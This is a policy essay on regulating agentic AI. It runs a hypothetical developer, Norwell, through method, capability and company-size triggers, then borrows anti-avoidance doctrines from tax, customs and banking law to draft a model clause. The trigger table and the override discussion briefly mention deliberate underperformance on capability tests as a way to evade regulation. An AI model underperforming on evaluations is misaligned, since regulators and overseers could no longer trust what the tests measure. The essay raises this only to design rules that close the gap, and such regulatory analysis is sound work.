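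The rules on systemic risk presume that Norwell's model has high-impact capabilities because Norwell passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and Norwell bears the burden of showing otherwise. Submitting an argument doesn't suspend its duties. Norwell also can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission considers that the risk still exists and needs managing. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria it must consider, listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, include the number of weights, the data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

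A tool-only rule could copy this structure, with a declared agentic stage in place of the FLOP figure, but it would need a fixed level of ability. The EU compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time, so its threshold rises as the field improves, and Hobbhahn and colleagues would update their reference model every six months. With a rising threshold, a tool-only rule could stop covering Norwell's office agent because a competitor had built a better one, even though Norwell's would still be just as much an agent.

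### Norwell under each trigger

Suppose the triggers read as follows:

- **Method:** any training, by anyone, on weights in the product, in which the model acts over several turns or imitates records of agents.
- **Capability:** a 50% time horizon above two hours on office tasks, as measured by the regulator.
- **Company:** more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development.

Norwell spends $200 million a year. Its certified weights have a horizon of 30 minutes, which rises to three hours with the contractor's adapter and to six hours after the office training. These numbers are invented.

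Under the method trigger, Norwell has to file before the contractor starts, before the office training, and before it turns on learning from live use. Under the capability trigger, the result depends on what the regulator tests, because the main weights pass as a tool on their own but not with the adapter. The test also comes after that training is over. The office training doubles the horizon, but only another test would show this. The company trigger never applies to Norwell.

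| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | All three of Norwell's agentic stages, before they start | Skills from saved notes, or from weights with an unknown history | Chatbots trained to search the web; agent training that didn't work |
| Capability | Norwell's agent, however it gained its skills, if the regulator tests the whole product | Changes between tests; deliberate underperformance; skills outside the test | Models that can act only with the tester's software |
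| Company | Every model from the largest developers, including unreleased ones | Norwell, its contractor, and small firms that modify open weights | Large developers' translation and transcription models |
| Method and company together | Agentic training at the largest developers | Norwell, as above | Large developers' search chatbots |
| Either method or capability | Everything in those two rows | Undeclared training that the tests also fail to reveal | Everything in those two rows |
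| Method, with a capability override in both directions | The same, except models that prove they are weak agents | Developers that underperform on purpose to get out | Weak agents whose developers can't afford the tests |

Requiring both method and company would keep the number of filings small, but it would exempt Norwell. Accepting either method or capability gives the widest coverage but also includes the largest number of harmless products. The override keeps nearly all of that coverage. The maker of a search chatbot would still file a short entry, but could then ask the regulator to test the product. If the test measured a horizon of 20 minutes, the product could remain a tool. The regulator would have to run or check the test itself, because the developer would benefit from a low score.

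The override could also help a regulator find incomplete declarations. If Norwell declared only pre-training and reasoning reinforcement learning, but its product could complete three-hour office tasks, the regulator would have a specific reason to ask where that skill came from. Reasoning training alone seldom produces a good agent, so the likely source would be an adapter, a merge or an undeclared training run. Regulators could still use a company trigger to decide how often to test. They can't examine every product each month, so it would be sensible to focus most of their testing on the largest developers, which also keep the most capable unreleased models.

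## What tax, banking and customs law do about avoidance

A developer may be able to satisfy the wording of any trigger a legislature chooses and still sell an agent. Tax authorities have faced the same kind of problem for about ninety years. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that American taxpayers may generally rely on the tax code's detailed rules to plan their affairs, but that courts have developed doctrines to deny a benefit even when a transaction meets a rule's literal terms. Banking, securities and customs law also have anti-avoidance rules, which judge an arrangement by its substance or purpose rather than its form.

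These rules do four different things, and each would help with a different gap in training declarations.

| What the rule does | Examples | Gap it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Recharacterizes an arrangement | Substance over form; the Ford Transit Connect case | Agentic training under another name |
| Aggregates separate steps | Step transaction doctrine; integration of securities offerings | Split runs, contractors' stages, training after certification |
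| Punishes a purpose | Economic substance penalties; the UK's general anti-abuse rule; the ban on splitting cash deposits | Arrangements made in order to keep a stage off the form |
| Demands early disclosure | The EU directive known as DAC6 | Arrangements that the form's drafters didn't foresee |

### Looking past the label

The doctrine of substance over form goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another business, and she wanted to sell those shares herself. If her company had handed them over directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But the law did not tax shares that an owner received in a corporate reorganization. She set up a new company on 18 September 1928, had the old one transfer the shares to it three days later, then dissolved the new company on 24 September and received the shares.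 She sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

Each step of Gregory's transaction matched the statute. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), the Second Circuit accepted that the facts might fit the dictionary definition of every term and still fall outside what Congress meant. The Supreme Court agreed. Its test was whether the transaction, leaving aside the tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". A reorganization meant reorganizing a business, and Gregory's new company never did any business.

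The doctrine has limits. The Supreme Court affirmed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any lawful means, and it would have ignored Gregory's motive if the reorganization had been real. Courts can also accept form alone when the legislature has made a category purely formal. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), the Sixth Circuit let a family use a special export company to move money into a tax-free retirement account. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* explains the court's reasoning that Congress had designed both devices to be "all form and no substance", so the tax authority could not object that they lacked substance.

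A customs case is closer to Norwell's. Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles, paying a duty of 2.5% instead of the 25% charged on cargo vans. After the vans cleared customs, Ford had the rear seats removed and sold the vehicles as cargo vans, much as Chrysler did with its small vehicle. The trade court sided with Ford because customs officers normally classify goods by their condition on arrival, and importers may design goods to earn a lower rate. In *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2019), the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that classifying a vehicle as designed mainly to carry people requires considering its intended use as well as its physical features. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle related claims.

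A certifier applying the same approach to Norwell would ignore the name of the training method and examine what the model did during training. If the contractor had taught browser skills through preference optimization on whole episodes, the certifier would still treat the stage as agentic. Under the Ford case, an inspector may also consider what the company already intends to do to the product after inspection. *Summa Holdings* shows the risk of drafting a tool-only rule that defines agentic training as a closed list of algorithms. A developer could argue that the legislature had chosen a purely formal test and that nobody may look past the form to the substance.

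### Treating several steps as one

The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the US Tax Court's description of a taxpayer going from point A to point D who stops at B and C only to change the tax result. Courts use three tests to decide whether to disregard or rearrange those stops.

1. **Binding commitment:** when the first step took place, was someone already obliged to take the later ones?
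2. **Interdependence:** would one step have been fruitless without the others?
3. **End result:** were the steps parts of a single plan, intended from the start to reach a particular outcome?

The first test comes from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). A telephone company had transferred about 57% of a subsidiary's stock to its shareholders in 1961 and the rest in 1963. To qualify for a tax exemption, it had to transfer control, defined as 80% of the stock. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the two transfers as one because nothing had bound the company to make the second. According to California Tax Lawyer (2002), most courts have found this test far too rigid to use as a general requirement.

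The interdependence test has limits too. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners had given a conservation group options to buy three parcels of land at a discount. The tax authority wanted to treat the three sales as one, but the U.S. Tax Court kept them separate because the group could exercise any option without the others, depending on what funding Congress provided. Courts have also long considered the time between steps, according to the tax law firm Wood LLP.

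To apply the tests to Norwell, suppose it signed the contractor's agreement before applying for certification. Suppose also that a product plan from the same month describes "an assistant that completes office tasks" and schedules the office training for after certification, but that the company had not yet approved the budget.

| Test | Contractor's tool-use run | Office training after certification |
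|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Joined: the contract obliged the contractor to train and Norwell to pay | Separate: Norwell could still have canceled it |
| Interdependence | Probably joined: the adapter is useless without Norwell's main weights, although those weights work without the adapter | Unclear: joined only if the certified model had little value without office skills |
| End result | Joined: the plan depended on browser and command-line skills | Joined: the plan included it from the start |

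The contractor's run belongs with the certified model under all three tests. The office training clearly belongs with it only under the end-result test, and only because someone wrote down the plan. If Norwell had decided on that training only after customers asked for it, the result would resemble *Klauer*. The ten monthly updates in the earlier example raise the same difficulty. Each is useful alone and none commits Norwell to the next, so a regulator could join them only by proving a plan. A company that expected such a test might avoid writing its plans down. Adding up every stage in the lineage doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

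Securities law has tried to make aggregation more predictable. Companies that sell securities in the United States must register the offering unless an exemption applies, and many exemptions limit who can buy or how much the company can raise. A doctrine called integration prevents a company from dividing one large offering into several small exempt ones. From 1962, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used five factors to decide whether to treat sales as one offering: whether they were part of a single plan of financing, involved the same class of security, took place at about the same time, brought in the same type of payment and served the same general purpose. In *SEC v. Murphy* (1980), the Ninth Circuit combined sales of interests in about thirty partnerships to some 400 investors.

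Since 2021 the SEC's rules have also included safe harbors, conditions under which a company can be sure that the rule won't apply. Under one of them, offerings more than 30 days apart generally don't count as a single offering. This is easy to follow, but it would be a poor model for training, because Norwell could run a one-week update every six weeks, with 35 days between runs, and never have to combine them.

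A scheme can count as avoidance even if none of its steps is suspicious on its own. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* describes a 2026 ruling in which the court judged a scheme as an integrated whole, whether or not some of its steps were ordinary business transactions. Splitting or outsourcing AI training can also involve ordinary steps, such as hiring a contractor, loading an adapter or updating a product.

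### Punishing the purpose

Norwell's monthly updates most resemble the splitting of cash deposits. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and 31 U.S.C. 5324 makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. The offense depends on the purpose of the split, so a shop that makes small deposits because it banks its takings every evening commits no crime.

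In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered whether a person must know that splitting transactions is illegal to be convicted of it. Waldemar Ratzlaf had brought $100,000 in cash to put toward a casino debt. After casino staff told him about the reporting rule, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each so that the banks would not report them. The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, because the statute required a "willful" violation and the government had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement for this offense later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the person split the money to avoid a report.

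The U.S. Congress' *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010* (2010) wrote the courts' economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it both changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way and serves a substantial purpose for the taxpayer. The penalty for claiming tax benefits from a transaction that fails this test is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, add that good faith is generally no defense.

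The leading recent case is the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, exploited a mismatch in the 2017 tax reform through a four-step plan called Project Soy. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth step, an affiliate sold its interest in that subsidiary to the group's British parent, and Liberty Global claimed a $2.4 billion deduction to offset the gain. The company admitted that the first three steps had no substantial purpose apart from tax, and the government did not dispute that the plan mechanically complied with the tax code. The court voted two to one to deny the tax benefit because Congress had not intended it.

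Lawyers disagree over the word "relevant". The statute requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never passed section 7701(o), and the Tax Court held in *Patel* (2025) that courts must settle this question separately and first. Dissenting in Liberty Global's case, Judge Eid would have applied the doctrine only to disputes over whether a taxpayer had really done what a provision requires in economic terms. That would exclude the company's choice of when to sell a subsidiary. In August 2026 the full court declined to rehear the case, though three judges voted to rehear it.

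Norwell would pass this test. Project Soy's first three steps did nothing except save tax, whereas Norwell's agentic training made the model better at work that customers pay for. The training therefore changed the product meaningfully and had a substantial business purpose. Courts can also be lenient about purpose. Davis Polk cites *Perrigo*, in which a district court found that profiting from drug sales was a sufficient purpose for an arrangement that shifted those profits abroad. A purpose test would be useful here only if it applied to the way Norwell arranged its training. Norwell would then have to explain, for example, why the adapter was in a separate file, or why the office training began a week after certification rather than a week before.

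The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, suits that narrower question better. An arrangement is abusive if, in all the circumstances, it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this "double reasonableness" test, a court decides only whether a reasonable person could think the arrangement reasonable. The tax authority must obtain an opinion from an independent advisory panel and then prove its case. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel considered a scheme that paid people in gold bullion and did not think it a reasonable course of action. Since 2016, taxpayers have also faced a penalty of 60% of the tax recovered.

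Norwell would usually pass this test, because someone could reasonably think it sensible to hire a specialist contractor or respond to customers' requests. The rule would apply to contrived arrangements, such as ten runs with identical settings, each ending just below a reporting threshold, with an email explaining why. Because the rule is narrow, it is suitable for penalties but not for deciding what a declaration must include.

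### Reporting the arrangement early

The rules so far all operate after the event, but DAC6, an EU directive adopted in 2018, requires advisers, and in some cases taxpayers, to report certain cross-border tax arrangements within 30 days. The duty depends on hallmarks, which are features common in aggressive tax planning, such as a promise of secrecy, an adviser's fee that depends on the tax saved, or standardized documents that can be sold to many clients. Some hallmarks count only if a tax advantage was one of the main benefits. Reporting an arrangement is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a lack of response from the tax authority does not mean it approves.

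The EU's Court of Justice set one limit on reporting rules in 2022, when it held that a lawyer bound by professional secrecy could not be forced to alert other advisers to their own duty to report, because doing so would reveal the client relationship.

Similar hallmarks could work for training, since regulators can't anticipate every arrangement when they write a form. A regulator might ask for a report when

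- a contract forbids a training supplier to name its client to a regulator;
- a supplier's fee depends on the product keeping its certificate as a tool;
- a company sells ready-made adapters as a way to add skills without a new certificate;
- agentic training on a certified model is due to start within 90 days of certification;
- one lineage includes agentic training in a country where the regulator can't obtain records.

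The fourth hallmark would cover Norwell's office training regardless of where the computing took place. The first three would place part of the duty on suppliers, who may see the same arrangement across many clients. DAC6 likewise places part of the duty on advisers, because an adviser who sells one scheme to fifty companies is a better source of information than any single buyer.

### A model clause

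An anti-avoidance clause for a tool-only rule could combine these methods in a few lines:

1. The regulator shall classify a training stage by what the model did and what earned the reward, whatever name the developer gave the stage.
2. The regulator may treat several stages as one if they changed weights that the same product uses, and either the developer planned them together or less than a year separates each from the next.
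3. If a main purpose of an arrangement was to keep agentic training out of a declaration, the regulator may require a new declaration and impose a penalty.
4. No penalty applies if a person who knows the field could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable way to develop the product. The regulator bears the burden of proof.
5. A developer may describe a planned stage and ask how this clause would apply. If the regulator does not reply within 30 days, the developer may proceed without risk of a penalty for the stage as described.
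6. A developer that reported an arrangement before starting it shall pay no penalty under this clause.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply regardless of intent. Norwell would have to declare the contractor's run and could not use monthly updates to stay below a threshold, even if it had good reasons for hiring the contractor and updating monthly. Paragraphs 3 and 4 allow punishment only for contrived arrangements. Paragraph 6 extends an idea from the American penalty, which is halved for taxpayers who disclose, and gives developers who are unsure whether they must declare a strong reason to file.

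Paragraph 5 departs from DAC6 by giving some weight to the regulator's silence. A developer could exploit this by sending hundreds of questions at once, so the regulator would probably need a filing fee or the power to extend the deadline. Silence would protect the developer only from a penalty. The agentic stage would still need an entry, and the product could still lose its certificate.

### Evidence that such rules work

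The court cases show that governments can win, but it is harder to show that the rules discourage avoidance, because nobody records the schemes that companies decide not to try. The Liberty Global case is evidence that deterrence is limited. Eight years after Congress codified the doctrine, the company worked through sixteen versions of its plan with advisers in the United States and Europe, and it went ahead even though it expected the Treasury to close the gap by regulation.

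Enforcement had also been weak, and a rule that officials hardly use probably deters less than its wording suggests. According to Preng and colleagues, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used the codified doctrine sparingly until 2022, then began raising it much more often. Since then the Tax Court has upheld a 40% penalty in *Patel*, over payments to supposed insurance companies.

Britain has had a disclosure regime like DAC6 since 2004. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in 2012 that disclosures had helped the tax authority change the law and influence the market for avoidance schemes. But promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and the regime had done little to stop people using highly contrived ones. Disclosure seems to help governments close loopholes more than it reduces the supply of new schemes.

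Delay would be a bigger problem for AI than for tax. Project Soy took place in 2018, and the Tenth Circuit ruled in 2026. Ford imported the vans covered by its settlement between 2009 and 2013, and paid in 2024. Norwell's customers would have moved to another model long before a court decided whether its office training belonged in its declaration. Early disclosure and quick answers would therefore do more for a tool-only rule than a doctrine that depends on litigation.

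Liberty Global's case is an argument for having a general rule alongside specific ones. The Treasury first issued a regulation aimed at this exact mismatch, but the district court struck it down because the Treasury had not asked for public comment. The government then won with the general doctrine. AI regulators will also write specific rules in a hurry, and some will fail for procedural reasons.

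### Vagueness, discretion and research

Business groups and tax lawyers criticize the American economic substance doctrine for giving too little warning of when it applies. The New York State Bar Association Tax Section sent its *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) to senior Treasury and IRS officials within a year of the statute that codified the doctrine. Fifteen years later, Davis Polk complained that the Tenth Circuit's majority had not explained how to decide when the doctrine is relevant. The dissent from the Tenth Circuit's August order in *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026) argues that a test based on what Congress intended leaves too much to courts and the government. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Tenth Circuit Liberty Global Decision Unfortunately Supports Broad Interpretation of Economic Substance* argues that the doctrine should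 apply only when it is clearly needed.

Defenders answer that the wording has a long history. *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), a post on the Federal Tax Procedure Blog, argues that the statute and the older case law describe the same doctrine, and that Congress only added rules to reject certain arguments taxpayers had made. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a vagueness challenge to DAC6 in 2024, finding its main concepts clear enough. But a tool-only rule would start with no case law, so its drafters would have to supply examples, as the UK's tax authority did in its guidance on the UK anti-abuse rule.

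Another concern is that officials can change how they use a broad rule without changing its text. The tax lawyers Hani and Tebbs describe how the IRS relaxed the internal safeguards that had limited when examiners could assert the doctrine, then used it in several prominent disputes. An independent panel like the UK's would help if some of its members understood AI training and did not work for a competitor of the company under review.

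Without such a check, the IRS used the ban on splitting deposits to seize money from small businesses whose deposits looked suspicious. A Treasury inspector general found in 2017 that most of the sampled cases involved legally earned money, and Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. A pattern of small training runs is similarly weak evidence of bad intent, since researchers run many small experiments to save money.

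Broad wording could therefore discourage legitimate research. A university group that trains a model on ten short agent tasks might worry that a regulator would add the runs together and accuse it of hiding something. A safe harbor could exempt models below a set size that nobody supplies to others, and training in which the model takes a single turn without tools. Developers would design projects to fit these exemptions, so each one should cover only training the regulator would be content to see more of.

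Advance rulings would reduce the uncertainty further, but tax authorities limit them. The IRS announced in 2010 that it would not give private rulings on whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant to a transaction, and the UK has no formal clearance procedure for its anti-abuse rule. Governments fear that planners would use the answers to find the exact limits of the rules. The American approach is harsh, since taxpayers face a penalty with no good-faith defense and cannot ask beforehand whether the doctrine applies. An AI regulator has a better reason to answer questions, because it would learn about a training stage from each one before the run begins.

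### Where the comparison with tax fails

Tax disputes concern an amount of money. When the Supreme Court rejected Gregory's reorganization, it was clear that she owed tax as if she had received a dividend. Penalties are percentages of the unpaid tax, so they grow with the benefit from avoidance. On $10 million of unpaid tax, the American penalty would be $2 million, or $4 million if the taxpayer had not disclosed the transaction.

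Agency has no agreed unit that could play the same role. A fine proportional to undeclared FLOP would be trivial for Norwell, and one based on time horizons would depend on which tasks the regulator chose. Legislators could instead set the fine as a percentage of revenue or have the certificate withdrawn, but neither penalty would reflect how much agency the company had left out of its declaration.

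The lack of a unit for measuring agency matters more for some rules than for others. Recharacterization and aggregation transfer well because they produce an entry on a form, and no one needs to measure agency to write "forty turns, browser and command line, reward for finishing the task". Purpose rules transfer less well. In tax, a court can compare the money saved with the other reasons for a transaction, but a regulator would struggle to put a value on Norwell's tool certificate, which might have brought in customers as well as saving it the cost of a license.

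Tax authorities can also undo most of the damage from avoidance by collecting the money later with interest, but if a developer publishes an agent's weights under a tool certificate, a later ruling cannot recall them.

Writers on AI governance have mostly proposed specific fixes, such as Pistillo and Villalobos's rule for fine-tuning or Casper and colleagues' proposal to treat formal partners as one developer. Few, if any, have proposed a general anti-avoidance rule. The AI Act mentions circumvention in its preamble but gives regulators no general power to look past an arrangement's form to its substance.

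Yew and colleagues, who study avoision, recommend clearer statements of scope, technical standards and independent third-party risk assessments. In one of their examples, a company guides a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it so that it can argue it hasn't substantially modified the system, even though the effect may be the same. A standard could settle that case once someone had noticed it. They also suggest that loopholes may be inherent in written legislation. If they are right, fixing specific loopholes will always leave others that only a general rule can cover.
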